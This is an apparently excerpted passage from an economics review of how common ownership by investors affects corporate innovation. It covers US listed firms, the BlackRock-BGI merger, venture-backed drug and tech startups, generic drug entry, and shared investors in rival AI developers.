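Competition law may prevent commonly owned firms from sharing knowledge even when they want to. Researchers within a merged company can share anything with each other, but firms with a κ of 0.5 are still legally separate competitors, and an exchange about research can easily reveal launch dates or future prices. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that joint ventures between competitors can foster collusion in the product market.

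Even so, the law is fairly lenient towards joint research. In the United States, courts weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms under the "rule of reason" instead of treating it as automatically illegal. The European Union assesses some ventures as mergers and others under Article 101 of the EU treaty, which allows an agreement that restricts competition if its efficiency gains are large enough and it meets certain other conditions. A venture defined by a contract fits these rules much better than an investor informally passing news between two boards, which is the hardest channel to defend in court and leaves the least evidence for researchers.

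Insider-trading law is a further obstacle for listed companies. A fund manager who learns of an unpublished result may have to stop trading the company's shares, and many managers therefore prefer not to be told.

Companies may also not want to share their secrets with common owners. Under proportional control, a fund with equal stakes in two rivals raises κ, the weight each firm places on the other's profits. But if a founder owns shares in only one of the firms, a leak lowers the value of those shares, and the founder gains nothing from the rival's progress. The founder can turn down the fund's money, keep the fund off the board, or tell the board less. Any of these would protect the firm's secrets and leave the fund with less knowledge to pass on.

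## Evidence from listed companies

If the cost-cutting model is right, the effect of common ownership depends on which other companies a firm's owners hold. Antón and colleagues test this on US listed companies from 1985 to 2015. Firms patent more when their owners also hold companies with similar technology, and less when their owners hold companies with similar products. The two patterns almost cancel out on average, and the evidence that ownership causes either of them is weak. Other studies mostly look at the average effect, and some report increases, some decreases and some no effect.

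### Measuring κ, technology and rivalry

Antón and colleagues calculate κ for every pair of companies from institutions' disclosures of their holdings, filings by owners of large blocks, and records of the shares that executives and directors own. These sources omit smaller stakes held by other individuals. If a founder left a company but kept 3% of it, that stake would be missing from the denominator of κ, which would make κ too high.

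A firm's average κ towards all other firms in the sample is 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Backus and colleagues' figure for S&P 500 pairs in 2017 was almost 0.7, but this sample includes smaller companies and starts when index funds owned little.

The proxy for the technology spillover β is a patent-based score of the same kind that placed IBM close to Intel. Half of all patents belong to at least three classes, and the score counts every class. A second version, the Mahalanobis measure, also treats classes as related if they often occur together within one firm, such as computer processing and computer input and output.

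The measure of product similarity, a, comes from Hoberg and Phillips, who compared the words companies use to describe their business in annual reports. The vocabulary contains 61,146 words, and two companies that describe their products in the same words score close to 1. Both scores measure how easily one firm's research could help or hurt another, but they don't measure whether it did.

The next step combines the scores with the amount of research that other firms do. Let Gⱼ be firm j's accumulated R&D, with 15% written off each year, and let Tᵢⱼ be the technology score for firms i and j. Firm i then has two technology pools:

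full technology pool = Σ TᵢⱼGⱼ

shared-owner technology pool = Σ κᵢⱼTᵢⱼGⱼ.

Suppose a firm has two technological neighbours, each with $1 billion of accumulated R&D and a technology score of 0.5. Its full pool is $1 billion. If κ is 0.4 towards one neighbour and 0 towards the other, its shared-owner pool is $200 million. Replacing the technology score with the product score gives two product pools.

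The regression relates a firm's innovation to its average κ and the logarithms of all four pools. It controls for sales, capital per worker, institutional ownership, the year and permanent differences between firms. If the theory is right, innovation should rise with the shared-owner technology pool and fall with the shared-owner product pool.

Antón and colleagues measure innovation in three ways. The first is R&D spending relative to assets. The second is the number of patents, weighted by how many citations each has compared with others from the same year. The third is the market value of patents, estimated from how the company's share price moves in the three days after it receives each one.

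### Two opposite associations

The table gives the published coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. The last column comes from a simpler regression without the shared-owner pools.

| Outcome | Shared-owner technology pool | Shared-owner product pool | Average κ, simpler regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D relative to assets | 0.0051 (0.0023) | −0.0046 (0.0022) | −0.0002 (0.0008) |
| Citation-weighted patents | 0.072 (0.026) | −0.066 (0.026) | −0.006 (0.006) |
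| Market value of patents | 0.101 (0.030) | −0.102 (0.031) | −0.014 (0.006) |

All six coefficients on the pools have the predicted sign and are statistically significant. A 10% larger shared-owner technology pool is associated with 0.7% more citation-weighted patents, a 1% higher total patent value, and about 0.5% higher R&D spending at the average firm. A 10% larger shared-owner product pool is associated with decreases of almost the same size.

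This near-symmetry explains why the average relationship is weak. If every κ rose by 10%, both shared-owner pools would grow by 10%, and citation-weighted patents would change by less than 0.1%. In the simpler regression, only the market value of patents has a clear negative relationship with κ.

To show how firms differ, Antón and colleagues add 0.15, one standard deviation, to every κ and recalculate each firm's predicted patents. About half the firms gain and half lose. The researchers attribute the split to the relative size of technology spillovers and business stealing. But the pools enter the regression as logarithms, so the predicted change depends on the percentage by which each shared-owner pool grows, which depends only on how high κ was initially.

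If a firm's κ averages 0.1 towards its technological neighbours and 0.2 towards its product rivals, adding 0.15 to both averages multiplies the neighbours' pool by 2.5 and the rivals' pool by 1.75. The coefficients then imply 2.8% more citation-weighted patents. If the two starting values are swapped, the same increase implies 2.1% fewer. These percentages do not depend on the total amount of research by neighbours or rivals. The results therefore support the claim that innovation depends on which companies a firm shares owners with better than the claim that common ownership matters more where spillovers are larger.

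The effects are also modest. The sample averages imply a typical κ of about 0.11 towards technological neighbours and 0.14 towards product rivals. For a firm with those values, a 0.15 increase in κ raises all three measures of innovation by about 1%.

### How far the associations hold up

The online appendix casts some doubt on the near-zero average. When Antón and colleagues drop the firms whose average κ exceeds 1, which account for under 2% of the observations in the patent regressions, the coefficient on average κ (with the shared-owner pools included) falls from −0.008 to −0.198 for citation-weighted patents and from −0.010 to −0.351 for market value. A few extreme values had apparently hidden a negative relationship. The technology coefficients hardly change, but the product coefficient for citation-weighted patents shrinks to −0.044 and is no longer statistically significant with the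 simpler technology measure.

The theory doesn't predict this direct negative relationship, since sharing owners with unrelated companies should have no effect on research. One possible reason is that κ is high when a firm's own investors are dispersed, and dispersed investors may supervise managers less closely. In another appendix regression, firms with more concentrated institutional investors have more patents and more valuable ones. Controlling for this concentration leaves the coefficients on the shared-owner pools much the same.

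The patent results are strongest in the industries with the most research and the largest pools, including drugs and computers. In these industries, the technology and product coefficients are 0.105 and −0.105 for citation-weighted patents, and 0.210 and −0.222 for market value. The R&D coefficients keep their signs in this smaller sample but are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The R&D result is also less robust in the full sample, where the product coefficient loses significance when κ is averaged over the year's four quarters instead of measured in December.

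A link between common ownership and patents, but hardly any with R&D spending, could mean that commonly owned firms duplicate less research, as a study of venture-backed drug startups suggests. It could also mean that they patent a larger share of their discoveries. Citations are a shaky measure of patent quality after 2005, because patent lawyers then began adding hundreds of them to some applications.

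Antón and colleagues find it hard to think of another explanation for both associations. A boom in one technology could explain the positive one, because specialised funds buy shares in many of the companies working on a promising technology, and those companies also patent more. The year controls don't remove this effect, since they only account for changes common to the whole economy. But product rivals often work in the same field, so a boom doesn't easily explain why firms that share owners with their product rivals patent less.

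### BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors

Antón and colleagues use a merger between fund managers to better test causation. BlackRock announced its purchase of Barclays Global Investors (BGI) in June 2009 and completed it that December. A company in which BlackRock had a large stake could thus come to share an owner with companies that BGI had held.

The same economists used additions to the S&P 500 in their study of managers' pay, but these would be a less clean test here because κ now covers the whole economy. Any addition would affect every company already in the index, leaving only companies outside it for comparison.

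Antón and colleagues take investors' holdings at the end of 2008 and calculate what κ would have been if the two fund managers had already merged. The difference from the actual κ is the implied change, which they use in three ways:

- Method 1 compares the quarter of firms with the largest implied rise in κ with the quarter with the smallest. It tests whether innovation after the deal rose more at affected firms with large technology pools, and less at those with large product pools.
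- Method 2 sorts firms by the implied rise in their shared-owner pools instead. Affected firms are in the top quarter for both pools, and comparison firms are in the bottom quarter for both.
- Method 3 compares firms with an above-median rise in the technology pool and a below-median rise in the product pool with firms in the opposite position. The theory predicts that the first group should innovate more after the deal.

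| Estimate | R&D spending | Citation-weighted patents | Market value of patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, technology | 0.006 (0.006) | 0.06 (0.17) | 0.52 (0.25) |
| Method 1, product rivals | −0.014 (0.020) | 0.19 (0.35) | −0.61 (0.37) |
| Method 2, technology | 0.011 (0.012) | 0.19 (0.22) | 0.62 (0.32) |
| Method 2, product rivals | −0.005 (0.015) | 0.02 (0.19) | −0.09 (0.20) |
| Method 3, combined | −0.001 (0.004) | 0.63 (0.31) | 0.29 (0.40) |

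None of the methods detects an effect on R&D spending. According to methods 1 and 2, the deal raised the market value of patents at firms with large technology pools, but method 3 shows no clear effect on market value. Citation-weighted patents increased significantly only in method 3. Antón and colleagues prefer methods 2 and 3 to method 1, yet their summary reports no effect on citation-weighted patents.

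The evidence of a negative effect between rivals is even weaker. The effect appears only for market value in method 1, where it is significant at the 10% level, and it almost disappears in method 2.

The positive results are very imprecise. If the 0.63 estimate, based on 628 observations, comes from the same kind of model as the main patent regressions, it means 87% more citation-weighted patents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to almost 250%. The market-value result is also ambiguous, because a patent can be valuable to its owner both for the invention it protects and for keeping competitors out. If shared owners weaken competition, existing kinds of patents might become more valuable without any increase in innovation.

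Timing is another problem. Lewellen and Lowry (2021), in *Does Common Ownership Really Increase Firm Coordination?*, found that firms' different reactions to the 2008 financial crisis can look like effects of common ownership. Studies that rely on a deal completed in 2009 are especially prone to this error.

Antón and colleagues say that the available data and methods don't allow strong conclusions about whether common ownership promotes innovation. They did not find the expected negative effect between rivals, and could not tell whether this was because of measurement error, too little data or the lack of a strong causal link. The merger therefore provides weak support for the technology half of the theory and hardly any for the other half.

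### Re-running studies of the same merger

Many researchers have used the BGI purchase, and each had to choose a sample, an outcome and a statistical model. Gao and Xiao (2026) examine how much such choices matter in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*. They had AI agents re-run 324 finance and accounting papers that rely on 13 events like the BGI purchase. For each paper, the agents rebuilt the data where necessary and tried to reproduce the main estimate. They then repeated the analysis with other defensible choices, typically in 192 combinations.

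The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates among papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, 68% of the alternative analyses found an effect in the published direction, but only 25% did so with a p-value below 0.10, so the alternatives more often weakened a result than reversed it.

Studies of the BGI purchase had the highest reproduction rate, with five successes out of six. The agents had the original authors' data or code for three of the seven BGI papers in the sample, which probably helped. Across all the events, the agents reproduced 83% of estimates when they had such materials and 39% when they did not.

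Judging by their titles, the seven BGI papers cover subjects such as competition, wages, executive pay and corporate disclosure, and none is about R&D or patents. The innovation study by Antón and colleagues is not among them. The high reproduction rate therefore shows that researchers can measure the merger's effect on some outcomes, but it doesn't confirm an effect on innovation.

Some general patterns that Gao and Xiao find are reasons for caution about the innovation results. Claims with larger published t-statistics hold in a larger share of the alternative analyses. That share is about 20 percentage points higher for a claim with a t-statistic of 5.4 than for one with a t-statistic of 2. In the innovation study, the three BGI estimates that are significant at the 5% level have t-statistics between 1.97 and 2.08.

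The definition of the outcome was also most often the most influential choice. In the innovation study, whether the merger appears to matter depends on the method and on whether the outcome is market value or citations.

Claims about effects further removed from the event may also hold up less often. The merger changed ownership directly, but it could affect patents only if owners influenced managers, who in turn influenced laboratories. Claims about direct effects held in 65% of the alternative analyses, compared with 26% for claims about effects one step removed and 22% for those further removed. The 65% figure comes from only eight papers.

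Gao and Xiao point out that a low score doesn't prove a claim false, because some defensible choices add noise that can hide a real effect. They also ran each paper only once, and different agents might have chosen different alternatives.

### Why the other studies disagree

Most other researchers ask whether common ownership raises or lowers innovation on average. Chiao and colleagues find fewer patents, fewer citations and less R&D where common ownership is higher. They measure common ownership by industry, in a sample that ends in 2008. Their index multiplies κ for each pair of rivals by the two firms' market shares and adds up the results.

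This index can change when ownership does not. If κ is 0.5 throughout an industry, the index is 2,500 for two equal firms and 4,500 for ten, on a scale up to 10,000. In a regression, an effect of market structure can therefore look like an effect of common ownership. The index also leaves out technological neighbours in other industries, such as Intel for IBM, which give shared owners the most reason to favour research. Antón and colleagues' results would predict a negative average for a measure that counts only rivals.

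He and Huang (2017), in *Product Market Competition in a World of Cross-Ownership*, also look within industries but reach a more favourable conclusion. They study institutions that hold at least 5% of two or more rivals, and find that companies with such owners gain market share, form more alliances and joint ventures, and have higher innovation productivity. The owners they study are large enough to arrange cooperation between companies, and joint ventures can raise β. It is hard to tell what such owners do from an index of all institutional holdings, because the index also includes owners with small stakes and little reason to intervene.

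Borochin and co-authors (2020) find that the relationship between common ownership and patenting can be positive or negative depending on the type of institution. According to Antón and colleagues, this applies both to the number of patents and to how often other companies cite them. If so, an average over all institutions depends partly on the mix of owners in the sample. Index funds grew rapidly after 2008, so two studies could disagree simply because they cover different years.

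*Common Ownership and Corporate Innovation Strategy* (Chen, Guha and Haque Simu, 2024) uses 40 mergers between financial institutions from 1992 to 2006 and finds no significant effect of common ownership on R&D spending, patent applications or citations. Because the study follows the same firms before and after a change in ownership, its results are less likely than those of a simple comparison to be distorted by investors choosing innovative firms.

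They use a different measure. For each pair of rivals in an industry, they multiply each institution's stakes in the two firms and add up the products, ignoring stakes below 0.5%. Unlike κ, this index does not depend on investors who own only one of the two firms. If a fund owns 20% of each of two rivals, the index is 0.04 whether or not one of them also has a founder with 20%, who would halve that firm's κ. If the formula for κ correctly describes managers' incentives, leaving out strong independent owners makes a real effect harder to detect.

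The patent data end in 2006, which leaves little time for the later mergers to affect recorded inventions. Two opposing effects could also have cancelled each other out, since rivals in the same industry often use similar technology.

Chen and colleagues try to separate these effects by looking at the kind of patents firms apply for. They call a patent "exploitative" if at least 80% of its citations are to the firm's existing knowledge, meaning its own patents and those it had cited in the previous five years. They call it "exploratory" if at least 80% of its citations are to anything outside that existing knowledge. Earlier research they cite links exploratory patents to new products and entry into new markets, and exploitative patents to improvements for existing customers.

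After the mergers, the share of exploitative patents rose. This fits the idea that shared owners prefer research that takes fewer customers from rivals. It also suggests that the direction of research can change even when totals are stable. But citations to familiar patents indicate business stealing only indirectly, and a firm can take many customers from rivals by improving a product it already sells.

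In *Rising Markups, Common Ownership, and Technological Capacities*, Gibbon and Schain (2022) study 7,229 large European manufacturers from 2005 to 2016, only about 5% of them listed. They define a market as one industry in one country, and the average market has about eight firms. Common ownership was rare, but the share of markets with any common ownership rose from about 2.5% to almost 8%.

The study compares markets where common ownership appears for the first time with markets that never have it, giving more weight to comparison firms that resemble the affected ones. In industries with high spillovers, citation-weighted patents rise at firms that the common investors hold directly, while other firms in the same markets show no significant change. The 2022 draft gives the largest increase as 9.6% in the abstract but 13% in the introduction.

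Markups also rise in high-spillover industries, which resembles the intermediate region of López and Vives's model, where firms do more research but customers pay more. But a firm's first common owner may also be its first institutional investor, whose money or closer supervision could increase patents even if the investor owned nothing else in the industry. The use of small national markets is another weakness, because a German manufacturer may compete mainly with French or Italian ones.

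| Study | Owners and companies | Measure of common ownership | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antón and colleagues | US listed firms, 1985–2015 | κ between all pairs of firms | Near zero on average; positive with technological neighbours, negative with product rivals |
| Chiao and colleagues | Firms and their industry rivals, to 2008 | Industry index based on κ and market shares | Less R&D, fewer patents |
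| He and Huang | Institutions with at least 5% of two or more rivals | Whether a firm has such an owner | Higher innovation productivity |
| Borochin and co-authors | Different types of institution | Measured separately by type | Sign depends on the type |
| Chen and colleagues | US firms around 40 mergers of institutions, 1992–2006 | Products of stakes in industry rivals | No change in R&D or patents; more exploitative patents |
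| Gibbon and Schain | Large European manufacturers, mostly unlisted, 2005–2016 | First common owner in a market | More patents at directly held firms where spillovers are high |

The studies count different neighbours, owners and industries, which can explain much of their disagreement but not all of it. He and Huang, and Chen and colleagues, both used mergers between institutions and looked at rivals in the same industry, yet their results differ. The size of the owners' stakes could plausibly explain the difference, but no study in the table varies that alone. The negative finding by Chiao and colleagues and the null result by Chen and colleagues also show how much the results depend on research design. Neither supports the view that common ownership generally increases research among direct competitors.

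### Dow and DuPont

The European Commission had to judge the question in 2017, before most of this evidence was available. That March it approved the merger of Dow and DuPont, two American chemical companies, on condition that DuPont sell much of its pesticide business, including its research organisation. Only five companies in the world, including these two, took new pesticides from discovery to sale.

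The Commission noted that the same large investors held shares in the leading agrochemical companies. It reasoned that a company that innovates more takes future profits from its competitors, so investors who own shares in both gain less from the innovation. Market shares and ordinary measures of concentration were therefore likely to overstate existing competition. The Commission treated common ownership as background, and its main objection was to the loss of competition between Dow and DuPont.

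This reasoning about investors considers business stealing but leaves out spillovers. In the cost-cutting model with five firms selling identical products, common ownership reduces research only if spillovers are weak, with β below about 0.17. Strong patents on new chemicals make a low β plausible, but the average estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 would reverse the conclusion. A new pesticide is also a product innovation that may fail, and Stenbacka and Van Moer find that a small amount of shared ownership reduces that kind of research in both forms of competition they analyse. This supports the Commission's view.

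Common ownership could also have weakened the case against the merger. If Dow and DuPont already gave each other's profits a weight (κ) of 0.5, merging would raise κ to 1 from 0.5 rather than from 0, so their behaviour would probably change less.

Antón and colleagues recommend that competition authorities distinguish between investors who own direct competitors and investors who own companies with related technology. The distinction would be easy to draw for IBM and Intel, which patent in similar fields but sell different products. It would have helped little with the leading pesticide companies, because they compete for the same customers and work on similar chemistry.

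## Evidence from startups and drug development

Most studies of listed firms count patents by company, so they cannot show whether a shared owner ended one project or encouraged another. Drug development leaves a more detailed record. A new drug goes through Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, Phase II trials, which test whether it works, and larger Phase III trials before regulators decide whether to approve it. Researchers can see when one company's project enters the next phase and what a competitor with a similar drug does afterwards.

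Many of these projects belong to startups financed by venture capital (VC) firms, whose large stakes and board seats give them far more influence than an index fund has. A VC firm also decides whether to contribute to the next funding round, and a startup with nothing to sell can't last long without one. VC portfolios tend to concentrate on one industry or a few related ones, so these investors lose little if weaker competition harms companies in other industries.

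In 1995, fewer than 10% of startups had a VC investor that also owned part of another startup in the same industry or product market. By 2018, more than 50% did, according to Jillian Grennan and Michelle Lowry's *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024).

### When a rival in the same portfolio pulls ahead

In 2012 the VC firm NEA had invested in two Boston-based startups, Intarcia and Rhythm, that were testing obesity drugs in Phase I trials. By December Rhythm's drug had moved to Phase II. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which abandoned its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, describes this as a "horse race" strategy, in which an investor backs close competitors, waits for one to gain an edge and then cuts off the other.

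*Common ownership and innovation efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2023) tested whether this happens generally. The data cover 1,045 Phase I projects at 481 US startups backed by 764 VC investors, and 39% of the startups shared a VC investor with a close competitor.

A rival's progress could discourage any startup, whoever owns it. Li and colleagues therefore compare lagging startups that share an investor with the new leader to those that do not. After the leader advances, startups with a shared investor are less likely to advance their own project and less likely to receive more VC money. Other investors often do not replace the lost funding, perhaps because they take the shared investor's withdrawal as bad news about the drug.

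The effect on trials is large. Leccese (2025), in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, cites a fall of 0.53 standard deviations in the lagging project's chance of reaching the next stage, or about 27 percentage points if half of all projects advanced.

The lagging startup may stay open. Common owners redirect it towards drugs in categories where it doesn't overlap with the leader, and it forms financing alliances with large pharmaceutical companies in those categories. So shared ownership can change what a company researches, which the cost-cutting model could not represent.

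Li and colleagues find stronger effects in several circumstances:

- where research costs more;
- where the two projects use similar technology or belong to a narrowly defined drug category;
- where there was less competition to begin with;
- where the VC firm is less diversified or, for funding, owns a larger stake.

The stake's role fits the idea that control matters. In Stenbacka and Van Moer's model, a firm's own managers must decide to stop its research, but a VC firm can stop a project by withholding money.

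To separate the effect of a shared investor from the effect of the kind of startup that has one, the study uses the distance between startups, since a VC firm is more likely to back two that are close together. Leccese points out that neighbouring startups also hire from the same labour market, so location could affect a lagging project even without a shared investor.

### Less duplication or less competition

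Stopping the second project saves money, but it also removes a possible competitor and a second chance of finding a drug. The following example, which is not from the study, shows how the savings can be larger or smaller than these losses.

Suppose a drug with no competitor earns a profit of M, while two competing drugs earn 4/9 of M each, as in the earlier case of quantity competition. The lagging project has a 20% chance of success and needs another $80 million. The leading project's chance was also 20% but has just risen to 40%. The table shows how large M must be, in millions of dollars, for the lagging project to be worth continuing. The "Society" figure includes both profits and customers' gains.

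| | Separately owned startup | Investor with equal stakes in both | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two projects succeed or fail independently | 514 | 720 | 396 |
| The lagging project can succeed only if the leader does | 900 | never | 1,440 |

With independent projects and an M of $600 million, both kinds of owner would continue the lagging project before the leader makes progress, but only the separately owned startup would continue it afterwards. An investor in both companies saves $80 million by stopping the project. However, the chance that patients get any drug falls from 52% to 40%, and the loss to society is larger than the investor's saving.

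If the lagging project is a copy that can work only when the leader's does, it doesn't raise the chance of getting a drug. At an M of $1 billion, a separately owned startup would still fund it, mainly to take profit from the leader, while a shared owner would prevent this waste by stopping the project. But the shared owner would also stop it at an M of $2 billion, when the gain from price competition would justify the cost.

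Li and colleagues see both motives in their results. The effect is stronger where research is expensive, which they interpret as a sign that investors want to cut duplicate costs. It is also stronger where technologies are similar and competition is low, which suggests to them that investors want market power for the surviving project.

Similar technology is ambiguous evidence, though, because similar projects are also more likely to duplicate each other. An investor with board seats at both companies may also learn from the leader's results that the other drug is unlikely to succeed. The initial number of competitors is a better guide, because removing one of two competitors raises prices more than removing one of ten, while the savings from cutting a duplicate project are the same in both cases.

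To look for evidence of a benefit, Li and colleagues divide the number of approved drugs in a category by the total VC funding for startups working in it. They find more approvals per dollar in categories with more common ownership, but do not treat this result as causal. The ratio could also rise while patients got fewer drugs. For example, if funding fell from $500 million to $300 million and expected approvals fell from 2 to 1.5, approvals per dollar would rise by a quarter.

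Li, Liu and Taylor conclude that common VC ownership appears to have both social benefits and social costs, but do not claim to know which are larger. In an earlier draft, they put more weight on the harm, writing that common ownership leads VC firms to "stifle competition among startups, but only in limited circumstances". In *Welfare Effects of Common Ownership by Venture Capital Firms*, Arnold sets out a project to estimate the net effect in biotechnology by modelling both investors' decisions during development and the market for the finished drugs.

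VC investors also end projects for reasons unrelated to a rival. *How Does VC Activism Backfire in Startup Experimentation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how biotech startups choose among their own projects. Smaller and more focused VC firms interact more with the startups they back. Those startups progress more slowly through clinical trials and are less likely to go public. They tend to drop projects because others have priority, not because the projects lack money or quality.

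Concentrating on one lead drug can bring it closer to approval before the company goes public. But drug projects usually fail, and according to a ProMarket summary of this research, a startup whose lead drug fails may have no viable alternative. Investors may therefore concentrate on one drug too early even when they have no competing company to protect.

This affects how to interpret the study of rival startups, which also finds stronger effects for less diversified VC firms. Such firms may be quicker to abandon projects whether or not they also back a rival. Comparing lagging startups with and without a shared investor after a rival makes progress helps to rule this out, but only if the two groups have otherwise similar backers.

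### Which startup the investor favours

Leccese studies 33,796 technology startups worldwide that raised their first VC round between 2008 and 2019. He sorts them into about 200 business niches by comparing their descriptions with those of companies that a financial data firm had already classified. He counts only the lead investor in a startup's first VC round. By this measure, 29% of startups at some point shared an investor with an active company in the same niche, although only 13% of investors backed competitors.

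Leccese's model predicts that when a VC firm invests in two startups in the same market, the second will usually be the better company. By the time it makes the second investment, the firm knows the market, has seen how the first startup is doing and may attract stronger applicants. With stakes in both, it then has a reason to favour the better one. Sequoia, for example, invested in Pocket Gems, which made mobile entertainment, in 2010 and in Kiwi, a maker of mobile games, in 2012. Under the model, Kiwi is more likely to be the better company.

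The main estimates compare these startups with "solo" startups, which never share their lead investor with a competitor. In an average year, a startup has about a 25% chance of raising a funding round.

| | Difference from solo startups in the yearly chance of a round (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Later startup, after joining the portfolio | +4 |
| First startup, before the competitor joins | +10 |
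| First startup, after the competitor joins | −1 |

The first startup's chance falls by about 11 percentage points (0.26 standard deviations) when the competitor arrives, which is half the effect in the drug study. But most of this fall is the loss of an earlier advantage, and the first startup ends up only slightly worse off than one that never shared its investor. The first startup's chance of shutting down also rises after the competitor arrives, but by less than one percentage point a year.

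Part of the fall may come from the timing of funding rounds. By construction, every startup in the sample raises money in the year of its first VC round, and funding then drops. A competitor that joins a year or more later can affect only the years when funding is already lower. The main regressions adjust for the amount of money and number of rounds a startup has already raised, but not for the number of years since its first round.

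When an investor backs two competitors in the same year, both do better than solo startups. Leccese attributes this to the investor having had less time to learn which market or team is better, which gives it more reason to help both. The result also fits the timing explanation, because neither startup spends its early years without a competitor in the portfolio. A comparison within broad technology categories gives clearer evidence that competition matters. The first startup's chance of another funding round falls by 8 percentage points more when the new company is in its niche than when it is only in the same category.

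To separate a VC firm's influence on startups from its skill at choosing them, Leccese relies on whether the firm had previously backed competitors in other niches. Firms that have done this are usually larger and more experienced, which could help a startup in other ways. Leccese therefore describes the results as strong evidence that outcomes differ, not as definitive estimates of cause and effect.

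### Growth across a whole industry

Eldar and Grennan (2023) find in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* that startups with a common investor do better on average. Their study relies on changes in company law. A director who learns of a business opportunity through one company can be liable for passing it to another, so a VC partner on the boards of two similar startups faces this risk. The security company Alarm.com, for instance, sued its investor ABS Capital for misuse of confidential information after ABS backed a competitor.

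Delaware began letting companies waive this liability in 2000, and several other states followed. The liability depends on the state where a startup is incorporated, even if it operates elsewhere, so Eldar and Grennan could compare startups in the same industry and place but under different laws. Their sample contains 14,991 startups from 1995 to 2018. After a state changed its law, startups incorporated there became 11.8 percentage points more likely to have a VC investor with a stake in another startup in their industry.

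Using the laws to estimate the effect of such an investor, they find 1.14 more funding rounds, a 3.7-percentage-point higher probability of going public and a 12.5-percentage-point lower probability of failure. Startups with a common investor also have 1.8 more VC directors. The benefits appear mainly at startups with a VC director and are larger if that director sits on other boards. This supports the idea, from earlier work on VC portfolios, that investors share useful knowledge.

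The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The data are yearly, and the average startup raises 0.28 funding rounds a year, so 1.14 extra rounds would be four times the average. The method would also magnify any other effect the laws had on startups roughly eightfold, because the laws changed the investors of only about one startup in eight. Common VC investment was already rising before the laws, and two-thirds of the observations come from startups incorporated in Delaware.

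Many startups in the same industry are not close competitors. Eldar and Grennan mention five companies that shared the investors Benchmark and Greylock, including an internet television network, a maker of content for phones and a company with a box for renting films online. Such companies can supply or buy from one another, and an investor may gain by helping all of them. Two startups with nearly the same obesity drug have less to offer each other. That difference could explain much of the contrast with the drug study, although the studies also measure different outcomes. A startup can raise money and go public without producing more research, and one that an investor has diverted from its original project may still count as a success.

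### Generic drugs and the decision to follow

Drug companies also decide whether to follow a rival into a market after the research is over. When patents and other legal protections expire, generic drug makers can sell copies of a brand-name drug. The brand-name firm loses far more than the generic firm gains, because competition drives down the price. By one estimate, keeping generics out is worth about $4.3 billion to the average brand-name firm, while the right to enter is worth about $204 million to a generic firm.

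With these figures, a generic firm that gave the brand's profits a weight of only 0.05 would prefer to stay out of the market. Its largest shareholders often have good reason to agree. *Common Ownership and Market Entry* (Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol, 2025) calculates that, when both firms are listed, the generic firm's ten largest shareholders own on average $3.7 billion of the generic firm and $7.6 billion of the brand. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were the three largest shareholders of both Johnson & Johnson, which mainly launches new drugs, and Mylan, which mainly makes generics.

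Newham and colleagues examine 395 US drug markets that opened to generics between 2004 and 2014. They pair each brand-name drug with every generic firm that had made drugs in the same form, such as tablets or injections. Of the resulting 34,144 possible entries, 2.8% took place within six quarters.

A one-standard-deviation increase in common ownership lowers the probability of entry by 13% to 16%, depending on the measure of ownership. Where common investors hold more than half of the relevant shares in the two firms, entry is 1.7 percentage points less likely than where they hold none. The effect of complete common ownership is about half that of being the brand's subsidiary.

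These effects are large, but much smaller than they would be if managers followed κ exactly. In the calculation above, entry stops being worthwhile at a κ of 0.05. The average κ across all the pairs is 0.067, yet generic firms still enter even when κ is much higher. The calculation probably exaggerates the reluctance of later entrants, since the first generic causes most of the brand's losses. Even so, the gap suggests that shareholders' other holdings only partly influence managers.

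Markets where more potential entrants have strong ownership links to the brand have fewer generics in total, so other firms do not fully replace those that stay out. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of potential entrants with strong links reduces the number of generics entering within six quarters by 14% and delays the first by about three months. It also raises the probability that no generic enters by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 20%.

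Newham and colleagues suggest this happens because, if one firm stays out, the next would be the first to break the brand's monopoly, so an owner of both the brand and that next firm has more to lose from its entry. The remaining firms may also lack the experience to enter cheaply. The result contrasts with the suggestion in *Common Ownership and Entrepreneurship* (Eldar and Grennan, 2021) that weak competition between commonly owned public companies could create openings for startups.

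Investors might change their holdings because they expect a generic to enter. Newham and colleagues check for this using shared membership in a pharmaceutical share index, which leads index funds to buy both firms. The estimates are similar but less precise, and neither index membership nor common ownership shifts noticeably around the time a market opens. The study also treats private generic firms as having no common owners. Its main regressions control for firms' experience but not for every lasting difference between them, so some of the effect could reflect differences between listed and private companies.

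Patent settlements are a likely way for common ownership to reduce generic entry. A generic firm can challenge a brand's patents in court before they expire, and the two sides often settle. Newham and colleagues report that Xie and Gerakos (2020) found settlements to be more likely when the same institutions own shares in both companies. Schmalz and Xie later reached the same conclusion. Other studies find that patent challenges increase generic entry but that settlements cancel this effect.

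Generic firms' entry decisions are a close test of Zormpas and Ruble's prediction that shared owners delay the second firm's entry, but they don't measure research because generic firms copy existing drugs. To test Zormpas and Ruble's other prediction, about the first firm, researchers would need to check whether brand companies launch new drugs earlier when they share owners with the generic firms likely to follow them.

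## Shared investors in rival AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have an unusual number of investors in common. About 90 firms own parts of both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. But most of these firms appear to own small stakes, and insiders have most of the control, so the weight κ that either developer places on the other's profits is probably low. The case for a positive κ is stronger for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which build their own models and have also invested in rival developers.

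### How many investors back rivals

The figure of 90 comes from WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, published in June 2026 and based on data from PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment. According to a summary by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the shared investors made up about 42% of OpenAI's backers and almost a third of Anthropic's. Nearly 30 of them were private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often spread their investments. Private holdings are hard to trace, so the true number of shared investors may be higher. In September, a New York Times article, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, put the number at 95 or more.

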